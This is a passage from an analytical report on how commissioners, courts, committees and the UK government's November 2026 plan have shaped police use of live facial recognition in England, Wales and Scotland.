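Commissioners may have had more effect on the law than on any deployment. According to Computer Weekly, those who called for regulation over the years included two commissioners, Paul Wiles and Sampson, a House of Lords committee in three inquiries, and the barrister Matthew Ryder in a legal review. The Home Office maintained that the existing framework was "comprehensive" until its 2025 consultation called it a patchwork. The repeated advice probably contributed to that change, but so did the court cases and the government's wish to expand the technology.

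The Equality and Human Rights Commission has stronger powers, including investigating public bodies and asking a court for an injunction against unlawful discrimination. In August 2025 it said the Met's policy was incompatible with human rights law, and it was given permission to intervene in Thompson's case, which the Met later won. The commission does not appear to have sought an injunction over live facial recognition.

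In May 2019 the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the mayor's policing office, set conditions for the Met, including that it have evidence that the technology would not produce racial or gender bias in its operations. This condition did not delay the force, which adopted the cameras permanently eight months later, more than two years before Mansfield's team compared the software's errors across ethnic groups.

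Council motions had no more effect, as the later deployments in Newham and Islington showed. The Met does not need a council's permission, so a motion works only if the force wants to keep the council's goodwill.

### Scotland

In February 2020 a committee of the Scottish Parliament that oversaw policing concluded that Police Scotland had no justifiable basis for investing in live facial recognition. The force had planned to introduce it by 2026 and put the plan aside. In June 2026 the Scottish government confirmed that it wanted to be sure police use was lawful before any deployments started, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026). That suggests Scotland may yet adopt the technology, but for more than six years police there have not scanned crowds live. (They do search recorded images.)

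A Westminster committee had called for similar restraint, but the government rejected its proposed moratorium in 2021, as Biometric Update's *UK government rejects live CCTV face biometrics moratorium* reports. Neither committee could give orders to the police. The main difference is that the Scottish committee objected before Police Scotland had bought the technology, while English and Welsh forces already had cameras and trained officers and could cite arrests. Scotland also has a single police force, so one decision covered the whole country.

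Scotland has since added a regulator that is more independent of ministers than its counterpart in England and Wales. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Home Office consultation 2025 new legal framework for biometrics and forensics* explains that the Scottish Parliament nominates the commissioner, funds the office and receives its reports. The office also maintains a statutory code of practice. But the Parliament created the office after the committee had reported, so it cannot be the reason Police Scotland originally held back.

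One country is weak evidence for a general rule. The pandemic began weeks after the committee's report, and tight budgets could have delayed the project anyway. At most, the report gave Police Scotland a reason not to start, and nothing since has outweighed that reason.

### The Met's two years without cameras

After a few deployments in February 2020, the Met also stopped using live facial recognition until January 2022, although no oversight body ordered it to.

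The gap opened shortly before England's first lockdown in March 2020, and for months afterwards streets were empty and many people wore masks. The Court of Appeal did not rule against South Wales Police until August 2020, so the judgment cannot have started the gap. The judgment may have prolonged it, because the Met waited another six months after most restrictions in England ended in July 2021. The force may have spent that time checking its documents against the judgment, but masks and staffing could also explain the delay.

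The Met kept its old policy until September 2024, so the pause did not lead to a narrower one. Because the pause happened when the streets were empty, and for that reason, the Met did not have to fix anything before resuming.

### The British government's plan of November 2026

The Home Office promised to respond to its consultation within 12 weeks. The consultation closed on 12 February 2026 and the response came on 4 November, nearly 38 weeks later. Between those dates, the Met carried out most of its 295 deployments that year.

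The government intends to pass a specific law on police use of facial recognition and to set up an independent watchdog, which would help the government write a statutory code of practice. Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, gender and race. In extreme cases, the watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. Businesses such as shops would get a separate code.

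The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) says the law would cover law enforcement and some safeguarding work by police and other public bodies in England and Wales.

**Offences and watchlists.** Neither the announcement nor the introduction to the formal response sets a minimum seriousness for offences, though the consultation had asked about this. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports one example from the policing minister, Sarah Jones, who would not expect police to use the cameras over an unpaid parking fine. This excludes very little, because most unpaid parking penalties in England are civil debts that would not put anyone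 on a police watchlist.

The Home Office says police would use live facial recognition only when officers believe wanted people "could be present in an area". The Met's watchlist is so long that officers could honestly believe this of almost any busy street in London. The test would tighten current practice only if the law required officers to have reason to expect particular people. The same announcement praises checks on registered sex offenders at Carnival, which fit poorly with this wording because those people need not be wanted.

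**Authorisation.** The consultation had also asked who should approve deployments. The announcement does not name anyone, so it is unclear whether senior police officers would keep that role. In its submission, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the campaign group Liberty argued for independent authorisation and a list of permitted purposes, similar to the EU's rules.

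The framework would cover facial recognition, other biometrics and "similar technologies", and Parliament could add new ones later. The Home Office says it would cover overt surveillance, so covert use would presumably stay under separate law. The Home Office also wants the framework to help police adopt new tools, so the law would promote the technology as well as restrict it.

The requirement for independent testing addresses the main failure in Essex if the test comes before the first deployment, which the announcement does not specify. Essex could have gone ahead on the National Physical Laboratory's result alone, because the significant gap between ethnic groups appeared only in the street test. Testers would therefore have to examine the force's own cameras, settings and typical watchlist, and test again when any of them changed.

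The injunction is also a weaker tool than the ICO's existing power to order an end to the use of personal data. The ICO can issue that order without going to a judge first, although the recipient can appeal. The new watchdog could go to court only after a force had failed to comply with the rules, and would then have to persuade a judge. If the code permits what the Met does now, the watchdog will have no breach to take to court. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wanted the regulator to be able to demand information and issue compliance notices as well as seek injunctions. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026), in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*, argue that anyone who wants independent regulation has to accept that the regulator will refuse some uses.

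### What the bill leaves open

Webster welcomed the plan, but on 17 November he published a list of questions that the response had not answered. According to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he wants to know:

- which safeguards will be in the law itself and which only in the code of practice
- how police will measure necessity and proportionality
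- who will decide whether a particular technology works and is acceptable
- what "meaningful oversight" will involve in practice
- how national technical and operational standards will emerge
- how anyone will enforce the rules for businesses
- whether the new body will have enough resources

Whether limits are set in law or in a code may matter most for whether they stay narrow. Parliament would have to vote to change a limit in law, whereas ministers can usually revise a code with much less debate. A code would still bind forces more tightly than the policies they now write for themselves. Webster has watched recent deployments and found that practice differs between forces. A national code could correct this even if it did not reduce the number of scans.

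The government plans to put these measures in its Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet introduced in Parliament when Webster wrote. Until the bill passes, forces will keep using the new vans under the existing rules.

On 25 November the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into technology in policing, with written evidence due by 3 February 2027 (*New inquiry*, 2026). Most of the inquiry's questions concern how well police use technology and whether it saves money, but one asks what governance would keep that use proportionate and maintain public confidence. The inquiry covers live facial recognition alongside other technology, such as AI for handling non-emergency calls. Based on the record at Westminster, a critical report would be unlikely to stop any deployments, though it could give MPs amendments to propose.

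### Power, evidence, publicity or cost

Powers to stop police use of live facial recognition have worked when someone used them. The Czech cameras were switched off because the law banned them, and the Argentine courts kept a system switched off for years. The Court of Appeal only had to declare South Wales Police's use unlawful, because the force could expect to lose again if it carried on unchanged. But the ICO and the equality commission have strong powers and do not appear to have used them to stop police cameras. The threat of those powers may still influence forces, as it perhaps did in Essex. Giving the new watchdog a power to stop police use will change little if it is equally reluctant to use it.

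Evidence directly prompted the pause in Essex, but similar evidence has not stopped other forces. The Met carried on despite the ethnic imbalance among its false alerts. In December 2025 the Home Office published findings that the software police use for retrospective searches was, in some circumstances, more likely to wrongly include people from certain groups in its results. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the ICO asked for "urgent clarity". The Home Office says forces will be able to roll out a replacement from 2027. Once officers depend on a tool, evidence of a fault tends to lead to an upgrade while they keep using it. A rule requiring that evidence in advance could have prevented the first use.

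Publicity has a mixed record. In New Orleans, the superintendent paused the live alerts before the story came out. In Britain, the Home Office withdrew its immigration documents a day after the press reported on them, as Harkness notes, but the Manchester operation went ahead three weeks later. Publicity probably has more influence on elected bodies that have not yet decided, such as the New Orleans council, which has never approved live use.

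Cost could explain why Scotland held out longest, since the committee was arguing against spending money. In London, by contrast, the Met responded to a budget shortfall by doubling its deployments. Chicago and Detroit show that buying a system does not always lead to using it, but in both cities opposition came before the cameras went live. A local force that must pay for its own equipment has to justify the purchase to whoever sets its budget, which gives critics a chance to object before officers rely on it. When the Home Office pays for the vans, critics lose much of that chance.
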